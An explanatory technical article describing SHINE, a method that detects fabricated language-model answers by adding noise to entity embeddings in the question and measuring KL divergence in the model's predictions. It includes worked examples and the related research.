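# Detecting made-up answers from language models by adding noise to the input and measuring how the output changes

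## What the test tries to tell apart

A hallucination is fluent but false or unsupported output from a language model. Language models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and nothing in that process guarantees that the result is true. Detectors try to flag hallucinations automatically so that people can check an answer before relying on it. SHINE, a detector first described in November 2024, adds random noise to the name of a question's subject as the name enters the model and measures how much the model's predictions of the same answer change.

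### Aligned, misaligned and fabricated text

Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta, answered questions about the habitats of the pika, a small mountain relative of the rabbit, and the "Hornoda", an animal that does not exist. It said that the pika lives in rocky areas with sparse vegetation, usually high up in the Himalayas and other ranges, and that the Hornoda lives in the deserts of North Africa and the Middle East. Both answers were plain and confident, so a reader who had never heard of either animal would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

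The pika answer is aligned text, meaning that it agrees with the model's knowledge of the subject. The Hornoda answer is fabricated text, because the model has no relevant knowledge of the subject. Misaligned text contradicts the model's knowledge of the subject, as in an answer that puts the pika in lush steppe at low elevation on the Great Plains. In the SHINE work, that answer came from telling the model to contradict its own correct one, so it may differ from the errors a model makes unprompted. In a similar set of answers about sports equipment, the aligned answer for ice climbing lists crampons, ice axes and ropes, while the misaligned one lists skates and hockey sticks. The fabricated answer, for the invented sport of "Cycloling", lists a stationary bike, a balance board and a virtual reality headset.

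The developers counted a question about a real thing as known to the model if at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed with the Wikipedia article on that thing. But they defined alignment by what the model knows, rather than what is true, so a model that repeats a falsehood it has learned still produces aligned text.

The questions come from a benchmark in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The benchmark was originally built to test whether models admit ignorance. Liu, Wang and colleagues put real names and fictional names from an online fantasy name generator into the same templates, such as "What is the habitat of {}?", so only the name separates a question the model may be able to answer from one it cannot. Across the whole benchmark, which also includes questions with false premises, Llama 2 13B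 Chat refused 30.9% of the unanswerable questions, and GPT-4 did best, refusing 65.1%.

Those are old models, but newer ones still describe things that do not exist, some far more often than others. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined pieces of real terms and names into more than 60,000 plausible but fake ones, removed any that appeared in a text corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, and questioned 21 models. Llama 3.1 8B answered as if the invention were real 7.3% of the time, and Gemma 3 12B did so 73.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did so on 29% to 36% of questions about invented entities, depending on what the question asked for. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, more than 40 percentage points above the rate for comparable small models.

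Asking a model directly whether something exists works well on some models, but it is not a dependable check. With low reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B accepted invented entities as real in 4.7% of questions about whether they existed, compared with 61.5% of questions about what they meant. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar gap for invented technical terms, 2.8% compared with 35%, but for invented entities, such as festivals and elections, both rates were about 29%.

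Jung and Gonen found that a model's refusal rate on invented concepts correlates fairly strongly with its refusal rate on rare real ones (0.755), but only weakly with its rate on common ones (0.322). A model is therefore likely to treat an obscure disease or a minor festival much as it treats the Hornoda. These results describe what models write. They don't establish whether models also process rare and invented names alike internally, which matters more for SHINE.

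### Why the kind of error matters

Rewording the prompt can't make a model recall a fact it never learned. When an answer is fabricated, the model needs facts from an outside source, such as a search engine or a document, or else it should decline to answer. A misaligned answer may only need to be regenerated.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, compared questions a model doesn't know the answer to with questions it gets wrong despite knowing the answer. They put each trivia question to a model six times, labelled it known if every answer was right and unknown if none was, and set aside the rest. They then altered the prompts around the known questions, for instance by adding a persona, typos or a few wrong question-and-answer pairs, and the models got 4% to 24% of them wrong. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise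 at the start of the prompt produced the right answer for 9% to 51% of the known questions the models had got wrong, and for about 1% to 3% of the unknown ones.

Part of that gap follows from the labels, since "unknown" meant that six attempts had already failed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) handles this more carefully. It makes a similar distinction, calling an error a "semantic illusion" if some rewording, instruction or sampling setting brings out the correct answer, and a "confabulation" if none does. It then evaluates 14 published detection and correction methods, using only the original wording of each question. The seven methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and about 4% of the confabulations. Only methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected confabulations at a rate well above zero, and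 that rate was still only about 20%. Correcting confabulations therefore seems to require outside facts, but adding material helps little if it lacks the missing fact.

Kim and colleagues therefore advise trying equivalent phrasings before fetching anything. But their sorting procedure is no use to someone who has just received an answer, because it requires the correct answer for comparison, and a detector has to work without that.

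In one study, adding an instruction that let the model say it did not know reduced confabulations from 36% of wrong answers to 4%. In most of the cases that accounted for the drop, the model admitted uncertainty under at least one of the wordings tried. It asserted the remaining confabulations under every wording, and reading them more closely will not expose them.

Generating again does not always fix misaligned text either. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty even though it can produce the right one. If the model assigns nearly all of the probability to the wrong answer, a second sample will usually repeat it, so the user has to change the prompt as well.

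These terms do not match exactly, because a confabulation involves a missing fact and fabricated text involves a missing subject. A model may have a lot of information about an actress but not the year of her third film. If it gave a wrong year that no rewording corrected, the answer would count as a confabulation. But it would not fit neatly into SHINE's classes, because the model has information about the actress and none about the date for the answer to contradict.

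### Scoring an answer that already exists

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. An invented name like Hornoda usually becomes several tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, which the model receives in place of the token. Because an embedding consists of numbers, one can change it slightly in any direction, which is not possible with a word.

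The model uses the tokens so far to compute a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. These probabilities add up to one. To write text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

The model can also score an existing answer. If the question and answer are joined into one text and run through the model once, the model outputs a probability distribution for the next token at every position, using only the tokens before it. After "Pika is found in", for example, it gives a probability for "rocky", "open", and every other token in its vocabulary, even though the text already contains the next word. These are the distributions the model would have computed while writing the answer, before any sampling settings were applied.

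SHINE runs one pass with the ordinary embeddings and another with noise added to the embeddings of the name. The answer stays the same word for word, and each pass produces only numbers, so the two passes can be compared position by position. If a detector let the model write a new answer under noise, it would have to determine whether two texts of different length and wording mean the same thing.

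### How far a prediction moves

Comparing the passes requires a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and SHINE uses the KL divergence. For an original distribution P and a changed distribution Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) ),

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its old and new probability, weighted by the old one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

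Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens. Without noise, it gives them probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and with noise, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The noise makes the most likely token the least likely and leaves the other two tied. The first token contributes 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.109. The other two each contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about −0.139. The total is about 0.83 nats.

If the probabilities change from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), the first token contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.35), about 0.053, and the second contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.35), about −0.046. The third contributes zero because its probability stays the same. The total is about 0.007 nats, less than a hundredth of the first figure.

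The order of the two distributions generally matters because the first one supplies the weights, although both orders give the same number in the first example. The quantity measures how much the distribution changes, not how confident the model is. A model scores zero if the noise leaves its distribution unchanged, whether it gives one token 80% or splits the probability fairly evenly among three options.

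### The claim and what it takes to test it

SHINE rests on the claim that a model's answer depends on the subject's name when the model knows the subject, but hardly does when it doesn't. Adding noise to the word "pika" makes it harder for the model to connect the animal with rocks and high mountains, so its predictions for those words change. Adding noise to "Hornoda", a name the model doesn't know, has little effect. The rest of the question already indicates that some animal lives somewhere, so the deserts of North Africa stay about as likely as they were. A small change is therefore the warning sign, contrary to the usual intuition that unstable answers are the bad ones. Aligned and misaligned text are both about known subjects, so both should react to the noise, and telling them apart takes a second stage.

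The method is called zero-resource because it uses no outside facts, trained classifier or fine-tuning. The term is a little too strong, since someone still has to choose a cut-off between small and large changes, and SHINE used labelled examples to choose its cut-off.

To run SHINE, a tester must feed altered embeddings into the model and read the full probability distribution over tokens at every position of the answer. Commercial services generally accept text and return text, at most with the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. Outsiders can therefore apply SHINE only to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. Its developers used such models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. A company could run the test on its own closed model, but its customers could not check the result. Detectors that compare several sampled answers, such as SelfCheckGPT, need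 only the text.

Researchers commonly use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to summarise how well a detector's score separates good answers from bad ones. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the fabrication test, each pair has one fabricated and one non-fabricated answer, and the fabricated one should show the smaller change. Suppose two fabricated answers score 0.2 and 0.5 nats, and three answers on known subjects score 0.4, 1.1 and 1.5. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order (all but 0.5 against 0.4), so the AUROC is about 0.83. AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still perform badly at the particular cut-off its user picks.

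## Scoring one answer by adding noise to its entities

SHINE begins with the Model Knowledge Test, which computes a Model Knowledge Score from a question and a finished answer. The score is an average of KL divergences, in nats, and SHINE classifies the answer as fabricated if the score falls below a cut-off. Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024) describe the test in *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*. They have since revised it, and the steps here follow the September 2025 version.

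Most of the details concern how much noise each part of the question gets. One of them lowers the scores of names with unlikely spellings, regardless of what the model knows about them.

### Finding the entities

SHINE adds noise to the entities in a question, meaning its names and noun phrases. It finds them with spaCy, an open-source library for processing language, using the small English model en_core_web_sm. It takes every named entity that spaCy recognises, such as a person or a country, and then every noun chunk that doesn't overlap one. A noun chunk is a noun and the words attached to it, like "the habitat". SHINE leaves out question words and pronouns.

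"What is the habitat of Pika?" therefore contains two entities, "the habitat" and "Pika". The question about ice climbing contains three, "equipment", "playing environment" and "Iceclimbing", which the benchmark spells as one word. Entities come only from the question. The pika answer mentions the Himalayas, but the method adds no noise to that name because the test measures how much the answer depends on what the user asked about.

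The overlap rule can treat similar questions differently. In "Tell me a bio of the actress Anna May Wong", spaCy should recognise the name. The rule then drops the longer chunk "the actress Anna May Wong" because it overlaps the name, so "actress" gets no noise. If spaCy misses a name, the whole chunk counts as one entity and the job gets noise too. This could matter a lot for invented biographies, where much of the text may follow from the job alone. For example, Llama 2 13B Chat credited the "documentary filmmaker Carolina Portesi Peroni" with award-winning films on social justice and the environment. With noise on "documentary filmmaker", the predictions for the words describing her films would probably change, and the answer would look less fabricated. Anyone running the test should print the list of entities before trusting the score.

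### Weighting the entities by attention

Not every entity matters equally to the answer, so SHINE gives more noise to those the model draws on most. When a language model processes a token, its attention mechanism assigns numbers to the earlier tokens, and these determine how much information it takes from each. SHINE runs the question and answer through the model once and adds up the attention that each entity's tokens receive while the model predicts the answer. For entity number l out of L, call this sum att_l. The attention weight is

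a_l = exp(k_att · att_l) / exp(k_att · max(att_1, …, att_L)).

The entity with the most attention gets a weight of 1, and the others get less. The constant k_att controls how steeply the weight falls. At zero, all entities get the same weight, and at large values nearly all the noise goes to the entity with the most attention. Lee and colleagues set k_att to 0.1.

In the pika question, "the habitat" received attention of 8.02 and "Pika" received 17.69. The difference is 9.67, so "the habitat" gets exp(−0.1 × 9.67), or about 0.38, and "Pika" gets 1. The same calculation for four questions gives these weights:

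| Subject of the question | Entity | Attention | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pika (real) | the habitat | 8.02 | 0.38 |
| | Pika | 17.69 | 1 |
| Hornoda (invented) | the habitat | 6.95 | 0.65 |
| | Hornoda | 11.25 | 1 |
| Ice climbing (real) | equipment | 8.30 | 0.07 |
| | playing environment | 17.62 | 0.17 |
| | Iceclimbing | 35.25 | 1 |
| Cycloling (invented) | equipment | 5.29 | 0.14 |
| | playing environment | 18.36 | 0.52 |
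| | Cycloling | 24.83 | 1 |

In both pairs, the generic phrases get larger weights when the name is invented. This is partly because the answers about invented subjects are shorter, and the attention sums grow with answer length. But the ratios also differ. "Pika" received 2.2 times as much attention as "the habitat", and "Hornoda" only 1.6 times as much.

Two pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but if it holds, it would slightly weaken the test. A fabricated answer would depend mostly on the generic words in the question, so adding noise to those words would change the model's predictions and raise the answer's score, which should be low. The effect is probably small, since Lee and colleagues found that changing k_att made little difference to SHINE's accuracy.

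Because the attention sums grow with the answer's length, nearly all the noise in a long answer, such as a biography, goes to whichever entity gets the most attention. If an answer about the pika were twice as long and both sums doubled, the weight of "the habitat" would fall from 0.38 to about 0.14. The sums also depend on how a program combines the model's layers and attention heads, so a k_att of 0.1 suits only sums on a similar scale.

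### Reducing the noise for unlikely names

SHINE then adjusts the noise according to how well the model can predict the spelling of each entity. Suppose entity l consists of K tokens, t_1 to t_K. Its final weight is

w_l = a_l / ( 1 − (1/K) · Σ √(k−1) · ln Pr(t_k | t_1, …, t_{k−1}) ),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to K. Pr(t_k | t_1, …, t_{k−1}) is the probability the model gives to the entity's k-th token after seeing only the earlier tokens of the same entity, without the question around it. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the denominator is at least 1 and the adjustment can only reduce the noise. The factor √(k−1) gives later tokens more influence and removes the first token altogether, since √0 is zero.

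For example, suppose two names each have three tokens and an attention weight of 1. In the more likely name, the second and third tokens have log-probabilities of −2 and −1, or probabilities of about 14% and 37%. The sum is 1 × (−2) + 1.41 × (−1), or about −3.41. Dividing by three gives −1.14, so the denominator is 2.14 and the weight is about 0.47.

For the unlikely name, the log-probabilities are −8 and −7, or probabilities of roughly 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 1,100. The sum is about −17.9, the denominator is 6.97, and the weight is about 0.14. The more likely name therefore gets more than three times as much noise.

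SHINE sets the overall noise scale at ten times σ0, the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings across the benchmark. After weighting, the likelier name gets noise with a standard deviation of 4.68σ0, and the unlikely one gets 1.44σ0. Cosine similarity shows how much this disturbs them. It equals 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and is near 0 if their directions are unrelated. If the coordinates of an embedding have mean zero and standard deviation σ0, and there are thousands of them, independent noise of s times σ0 leaves a cosine similarity to the original of about

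1 / √(1 + s²).

This is about 0.21 for the more likely name and 0.57 for the unlikely one. The noise removes most of the more likely name's original direction but leaves the unlikely name's direction roughly unchanged.

Less noise usually changes the predictions less, and a smaller change counts as evidence of fabrication. The unlikely name therefore tends to make the answer look more fabricated, regardless of how the model uses the name. Lee and colleagues introduced the adjustment deliberately, because models tend to fabricate answers about things that were rare in their training data, and the model's own probability for a name is a reasonable stand-in for how often the name appeared there. The Model Knowledge Score thus combines a measurement of how much the answer depends on the name with a prior guess that the model doesn't know unlikely names.

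That guess will often be right, but it makes the score harder to interpret. A low score for "Hornoda" may mean that the model ignored the name, that SHINE added little noise to it, or both. The weights can't account for the whole effect, because an early trial on 36 answers gave every name equal noise and fabricated answers still changed less. How much the weights add is unclear, since Lee and colleagues kept the likelihood term in place when they tested sensitivity to the noise scale, k_att and the averaging fraction.

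A tester can check this by setting w_l equal to a_l and scoring the same answers again. SHINE's second stage, the Alignment Test, already computes its noise this way, so the comparison needs little new code. The tester would also need to adjust the noise scale, because removing the likelihood term makes the noise stronger overall.

The likelihood term is also a rough measure of rarity:

- A name that consists of a single token gets no reduction at all, because the formula ignores the first token.
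- Longer names get more reduction even if each token is equally predictable. With a log-probability of −2 for every token after the first, a two-token name has its weight halved, and a six-token name has it cut to about 0.26.
- An ordinary phrase can look unlikely. Many nouns can follow "the", so "habitat" might have a log-probability of −9 in that position. "The habitat" would then have its weight multiplied by 0.18, although every model knows what a habitat is.

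The effect is useful for ordinary phrases because it keeps the noise on the name and off the generic words. It is more troublesome for long names, because tokenizers tend to split uncommon words, including foreign names and technical terms that the model may have learned well.

Rare but correct facts cause trouble for other detectors too. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, describe EPGS, a detector that also adds Gaussian noise to the input embeddings but measures gradients, which indicate how the model's weights would have to change to make the answer more likely. They acknowledge that EPGS may flag rare facts as hallucinations and argue that such caution is desirable when the stakes are high. That argument is fair if someone can easily look the fact up, but weaker if a program withholds every flagged answer, because users would then lose correct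 answers about obscure subjects, which may be hard to find elsewhere.

### Adding the noise

For each entity, SHINE draws a random vector for every token from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

σ_l = w_l · σ, where σ = 10σ0.

It adds these vectors to the entity's embeddings wherever the entity occurs in the question and the answer, and leaves all other embeddings unchanged. As the formula is written, each occurrence gets the same random vectors, so the name changes in the same way each time, as if the question and answer were both about some other, garbled subject.

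The noise has to cover the answer as well as the question. The answer about the pika begins with "Pika", so if the noise covered only the question, the model could still use the intact name in the answer to predict rocks and high mountains.

SHINE searches for exact matches, so this protection can fail when the question and answer spell an entity differently. One benchmark question contains "Iceclimbing", but the answer has "Ice climbing". Another is about the form of government in "Montegro", and Llama 2 13B Chat corrects the name to "Montenegro" without comment and answers that it is a parliamentary republic. An exact search doesn't find "Montegro" in that answer, so SHINE adds no noise to "Montenegro". The model can then predict "parliamentary republic" from the answer's own text, however badly the noise has damaged the question. This lowers the score and makes a correct answer look fabricated.

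Lee and colleagues assume that prompts are unambiguous and that their terms have no synonyms, which is unlikely to hold in practice. Users misspell names, and models correct the spelling or shorten "Anna May Wong" to "Wong". Some tokenizers also produce different tokens for the same word depending on whether a space comes before it, so a program that compares token IDs can fail to match identically spelled words. Searching for variants and adding noise to them too would help, but it would change the scores and require a new cut-off.

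SHINE then runs the model again. If P_i is the original distribution for answer token i and Q_i is the distribution with noise, the change at that token is

MKS_i = KL(P_i ‖ Q_i).

Lee and colleagues' notation indexes positions slightly inconsistently. They define the distribution at position i as the prediction for token i + 1, but elsewhere they use it to look up the probability of token i. A program should score each answer token with the distribution the model outputs one position earlier. Otherwise it will leave out the prediction for the answer's first token and include a prediction for whatever comes after the answer.

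The KL divergence becomes infinite if a probability under noise rounds to zero while the original one does not. Using log probabilities in at least 32-bit precision prevents most of these cases.

### From token changes to one score

An answer of N tokens yields N divergences, and many of them are small even when the model knows the subject well. Lee and colleagues noticed this in an answer about the red kite, a bird of prey. The first sentence says that the bird is a scavenger that feeds on carrion, small mammals and insects, and the second says that it keeps other scavengers and prey species in balance. When Lee and colleagues added noise to the bird's name, the divergences were relatively small for tokens late in the answer.

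In both passes, the model has the first sentence in its input when it predicts the second. Once "scavenger" and "carrion" are in the text, a remark about the balance of the ecosystem is likely whether or not the model can recognize the name. The information behind the second sentence may have come from the name originally, but the first sentence now supplies it in ordinary words, which have no noise added.

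A plain average would let these later tokens drag down the score of a good answer. SHINE sorts the divergences from largest to smallest and averages only the top part:

MKS = (1/m) · (MKS_(1) + MKS_(2) + … + MKS_(m)), with m = ⌈p · N⌉.

Here MKS_(1) is the largest value, MKS_(2) the next largest, and so on. The fraction p is 0.5, and p · N is rounded up, as the brackets show, so an answer of seven tokens contributes its four largest values.

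Suppose an answer has six tokens with divergences of 2.0, 1.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 nats. The mean of all six is 0.75 nats. The score is the mean of the top half (2.0, 1.4 and 0.8), which is 1.4 nats.

The answer's length still affects the score. If the model added a second sentence of six tokens unaffected by the noise, the top half would include all six of the original values, and the score would fall to 0.75. The plain mean would fall to about 0.38. Both would drop by half, although the model's knowledge has not changed. Padding can therefore make a sound answer look fabricated, and a cut-off chosen on one-sentence answers may be too strict for biographies.

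Lee and colleagues also tried passing values from token to token, following an earlier method, so that a word's value would include some of the change in the words it depended on. This performed poorly, and they settled on the top half. The exact fraction made little difference.

The average includes function words such as "the" and "is", though removing them made no significant difference. The model's predictions for these words sometimes changed a great deal under noise, mostly inside phrases closely tied to the subject. A plausible reason is that sentences about a known subject tend to follow typical wording, and adding noise to the subject's name makes other wordings likely, even at function words.

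The formula also includes the tokens of the name where it appears in the answer. Lee and colleagues left those tokens out in the early trial, but the printed definition of the Model Knowledge Score does not exclude them. A model can usually predict a name it has never seen before by copying it from the question, and noise on the question interferes with the copying. These tokens may therefore change a lot in fabricated answers too. In a short answer such as "Spuz Shijan is a dictatorship", about an invented country, they could fill most of the top half. Excluding the name is a sensible variant to try, and it would again need its own cut-off.

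The noise is random, so one draw may disturb a name more than another draw does. SHINE therefore repeats the calculation with ten random seeds, and the simplest way to combine the results is to average the ten scores. Averaging each token's divergence over the seeds before taking the top half gives an equal or lower score. Either order is reasonable, but a tester must use the same one when choosing the cut-off and when applying it.

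### The whole procedure and its cost

The steps fit into a short program:

```
function model_knowledge_score(question, answer):
    tokens = tokenize(question + answer)
    clean, attention = run_model(embed(tokens))
    entities = named entities and remaining noun chunks in question

    for each entity S:
        att(S) = total attention to S while predicting the answer

    for each entity S with tokens t_1 ... t_K:
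        a = exp(0.1 * (att(S) - largest att))
        u = -(1/K) * sum over k of
              sqrt(k-1) * ln Pr(t_k | t_1 ... t_(k-1))
        w(S) = a / (1 + u)

    for seed = 1 to 10:
        E = embed(tokens)
        for each entity S:
            noise = K Gaussian vectors, mean 0, std w(S) * 10 * sigma0
            add noise to E wherever S occurs in question or answer
        noisy = run_model(E)
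        changes = KL(clean, noisy) at the prediction of each answer token
        score(seed) = mean of the largest half of changes

    return mean of the ten scores
```

Scoring an answer takes eleven forward passes over the question and answer, one with clean embeddings and ten with noise. The likelihood term adds a short pass over the tokens of each entity, so the pika question requires eleven full passes and two short ones. The program can keep the clean predictions in memory and discard each noisy set after computing its divergences. If memory allows, the model can process all ten noisy copies in one batch.

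Scoring an answer this way takes about as much arithmetic as sampling ten new answers of the same length, since the model has to process every token either way. But scoring is much faster, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, while it has to generate a new answer one token at a time. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, SHINE's Alignment Test, which relies on the same kind of noisy pass as this method, took under two seconds per example, compared with 60.44 seconds for SelfCheckGPT.

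Scoring an answer this way requires only forward passes, whereas EPGS needs backward passes to compute its gradients. Liew and colleagues list the resulting delay as one of EPGS's limitations.

### How much noise to use

The overall scale σ matters more than the other settings. Lee and colleagues tested several values on Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using the questions about real and invented things and a set of biographies. SHINE performed well with σ between 10σ0 and 20σ0, and worse at 5σ0 and 30σ0. For the two three-token names worked out earlier, those scales would leave the following cosine similarities to the original embeddings:

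| Noise scale σ | Likelier name (weight 0.47) | Unlikely name (weight 0.14) | Performance of SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5σ0 | 0.39 | 0.81 | worse |
| 10σ0 | 0.21 | 0.57 | good |
| 20σ0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | good |
| 30σ0 | 0.07 | 0.23 | worse |

These similarities suggest why both extremes do badly. At 5σ0, the model probably still recognises many of the names it knows, so its predictions change little and known subjects look unknown. At 30σ0, even an unlikely name loses most of its direction. The model then has nothing resembling a name in that position, and its predictions may change just because the input is strange, which raises the scores of fabricated answers. The test works between these extremes, where the noise hides which animal the question is about but not that it is about an animal.

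The noise is usually weaker than the figure of 10σ0 suggests. After weighting, the two names receive 4.68σ0 and 1.44σ0, and the early trial with equal noise used 3σ0. Only a single-token entity that gets the most attention receives the full 10σ0, which leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.10.

Tying the noise to σ0 makes the setting easier to reuse across models, since their embeddings differ in size, but doesn't make it universal. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to entities to find which parts of a model are involved in recalling facts. They tested language models and models that also accept images, with noise of one to ten times the standard deviation of the entity's embeddings. They wanted the model to give a wrong answer without producing nonsense, and found that a KL divergence of about 2 nats usually achieved this.

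The multiple that came closest to 2 nats varied from model to model. When the entity was written as text, it was 1 for Gemma 3 12B and 2 for Qwen 2.5 7B. It was 6 for the version of Qwen 2.5 7B that accepts images, when the entity was a picture. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, which also accepts images, multiples above 2 did not produce a usable number. Venhoff and colleagues calculated their standard deviation over the entity's own tokens and used no attention or likelihood weights, so their multiples don't translate directly into SHINE's. But their results show that a tester should not copy 10σ0 to a new model without checking it.

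One way to check the noise level is to raise it on questions the model reliably answers correctly until the predictions clearly change. The same noise should leave answers about invented names mostly unaffected. If both sets of answers change by similar amounts, either the noise is too strong or the method does not work on that model.

The amount of noise also matters for EPGS, at least on some data. Liew and colleagues tried four settings from 0.001 to 1, used 0.1 in their main experiments, and described the variation in performance as less than 2%. Their results only partly fit that description. For Llama 2 7B, the AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.77 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, it was 0.78 at the smallest setting, 0.69 at 0.1 (the worst of the four) and 0.80 at 1. EPGS adds noise to the whole question and measures something different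 from SHINE, so these results are little help in choosing SHINE's noise setting.

### How the first version differed

The simpler November 2024 version added noise to only one subject per question, measured the change only at content words, and used a fixed noise scale of 0.1 instead of a multiple of σ0. The relative strength of this noise depends on the model. If the embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.01, the scale equals 10σ0. If the standard deviation is 0.02, it equals only 5σ0, which would be too weak according to the later results.

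Adding noise to a single subject works for a question like "What is the habitat of Pika?", where the subject is obvious. It is less suitable for questions with several names, such as one about which actress starred in a particular film. The later version can add noise to each name, using the attention weights to set the amount.

In the second stage, the first version sent any answer that passed the Model Knowledge Test to an existing detector, such as SelfCheckGPT. The later version runs the Alignment Test first and uses SelfCheckGPT only for cases that remain unclear. Lee and colleagues also switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to an open-weight Llama 3 model for judging whether the sampled answers agreed with Wikipedia, and increased the share of labelled examples used to choose cut-offs from a fifth to a half. Differences between the two versions' results therefore don't come from the noise alone.

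The first version separated the classes fairly well. On questions about real and invented things, it flagged about 77% of fabricated answers, 7% of aligned answers and 8% of misaligned ones. On biographies, it flagged about 99% of fabricated texts, but also 15% of aligned and 18% of misaligned ones.

The formula for "familiarity" in the first version, from 2024, mistakenly gives unfamiliar names more noise, when according to the text they should get less. The later version corrects this by inverting the relation. If the current likelihood term were turned upside down, it would multiply the noise by about 2.1 for the likelier of the two three-token names and by about 7 for the unlikely one, instead of 0.47 and 0.14. Unknown names would then get the strongest noise, their answers would change more, and the gap that the test relies on would shrink. The direction of this term is therefore worth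 checking before using the 2024 formula or code based on it.

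## Why known text moves more, and when instability signals error instead

### Removing a name to find a fact

Lee and colleagues took the idea of adding noise to a name from causal tracing, a technique for finding which parts of a model recall a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran each sentence through a model three times. In the first run, without noise, the model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the name, which usually made the prediction wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the model's internal vector for one token at one layer to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that vector carried information about the fact.

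Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, could complete correctly. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, and they tested each statement with ten random draws. On average, the probability of the correct token fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the original value of a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. They concluded that the model retrieves facts about a subject as it processes the last token of the name, and that later layers copy the result to where it is used. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied noise of the same relative strength to four models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right, and also found an important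 site at the last token of the name.

SHINE needs only the first two runs. Meng and colleagues used the drop in probability as a starting point for locating facts, while SHINE treats the size of the change as evidence that the model had stored relevant information. The experiment by Meng and colleagues can't confirm that interpretation because it included only facts the model knew, but one of their low-confidence examples offers some support. No part of the person's name seemed to matter much, and the model apparently guessed that the person played the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt. A model could similarly make up an answer about the Hornoda from the word "habitat".

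An earlier token of a name sometimes matters more than the last one. When GPT-2 XL placed the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, the information came from "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" contributed little. SHINE adds noise to every token of the name, so it should work whichever token matters.

### Names a model recognises

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied what happens inside a model when it doesn't know a name. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then examined the models with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

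Some features were active almost only on the last token of known names, and others almost only on that of unknown names, whatever kind of thing the name referred to. "Michael Jordan" activated a feature for known names, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated one for unknown names. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine" differed in the same way. The unknown names in the dataset came from Wikidata, a public database of real things, so the same feature responded to obscure real names and to invented ones. This suggests that models process obscure and invented names alike, at least in this respect.

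The features also affected the models' answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature for unknown names, the 2B chat model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the feature for known names made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. Without that change, the model declined to answer. The effects were weaker in the 9B model.

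Attention heads, which move information between tokens, are part of the explanation. Some heads in the later layers carry facts from a name to the place where the model writes its answer, and these heads attended more to known names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to the name even when the model knew it. In SHINE's examples, "Pika" likewise stood out more from the generic words around it than "Hornoda" did.

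This is a plausible mechanism for SHINE's central claim. If the later layers take more information from the position of a known name than from that of an unknown one, damaging the known name changes more of what they receive. Noise may also make a known name look unknown, as one extra letter did for Michael Jordan. "Hornoda" is unknown with or without noise, so the model should treat both versions alike. This second effect is an inference, since Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the features directly instead of adding noise to the embeddings.

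But recognising a name does not guarantee a correct answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) found that wrong answers can depend strongly on the names and keywords in a question, so a large change under noise doesn't prove that an answer is right.

### The pilot with 36 answers

Lee and colleagues first tested the claim on a small set of questions, using a compressed version of Llama 2 13B Chat. For each of six topics, they chose two questions about real things and two about invented things. The 12 questions about real things yielded 12 aligned and 12 misaligned answers, and the 12 about invented things yielded 12 fabricated answers.

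They picked out the name in each question by hand and added noise of 3σ0 to every name's embeddings, the same relative strength as in causal tracing. This leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.32 between the noisy and original embeddings. They averaged the KL divergence over all answer tokens except those of the name, and repeated the test with ten random seeds.

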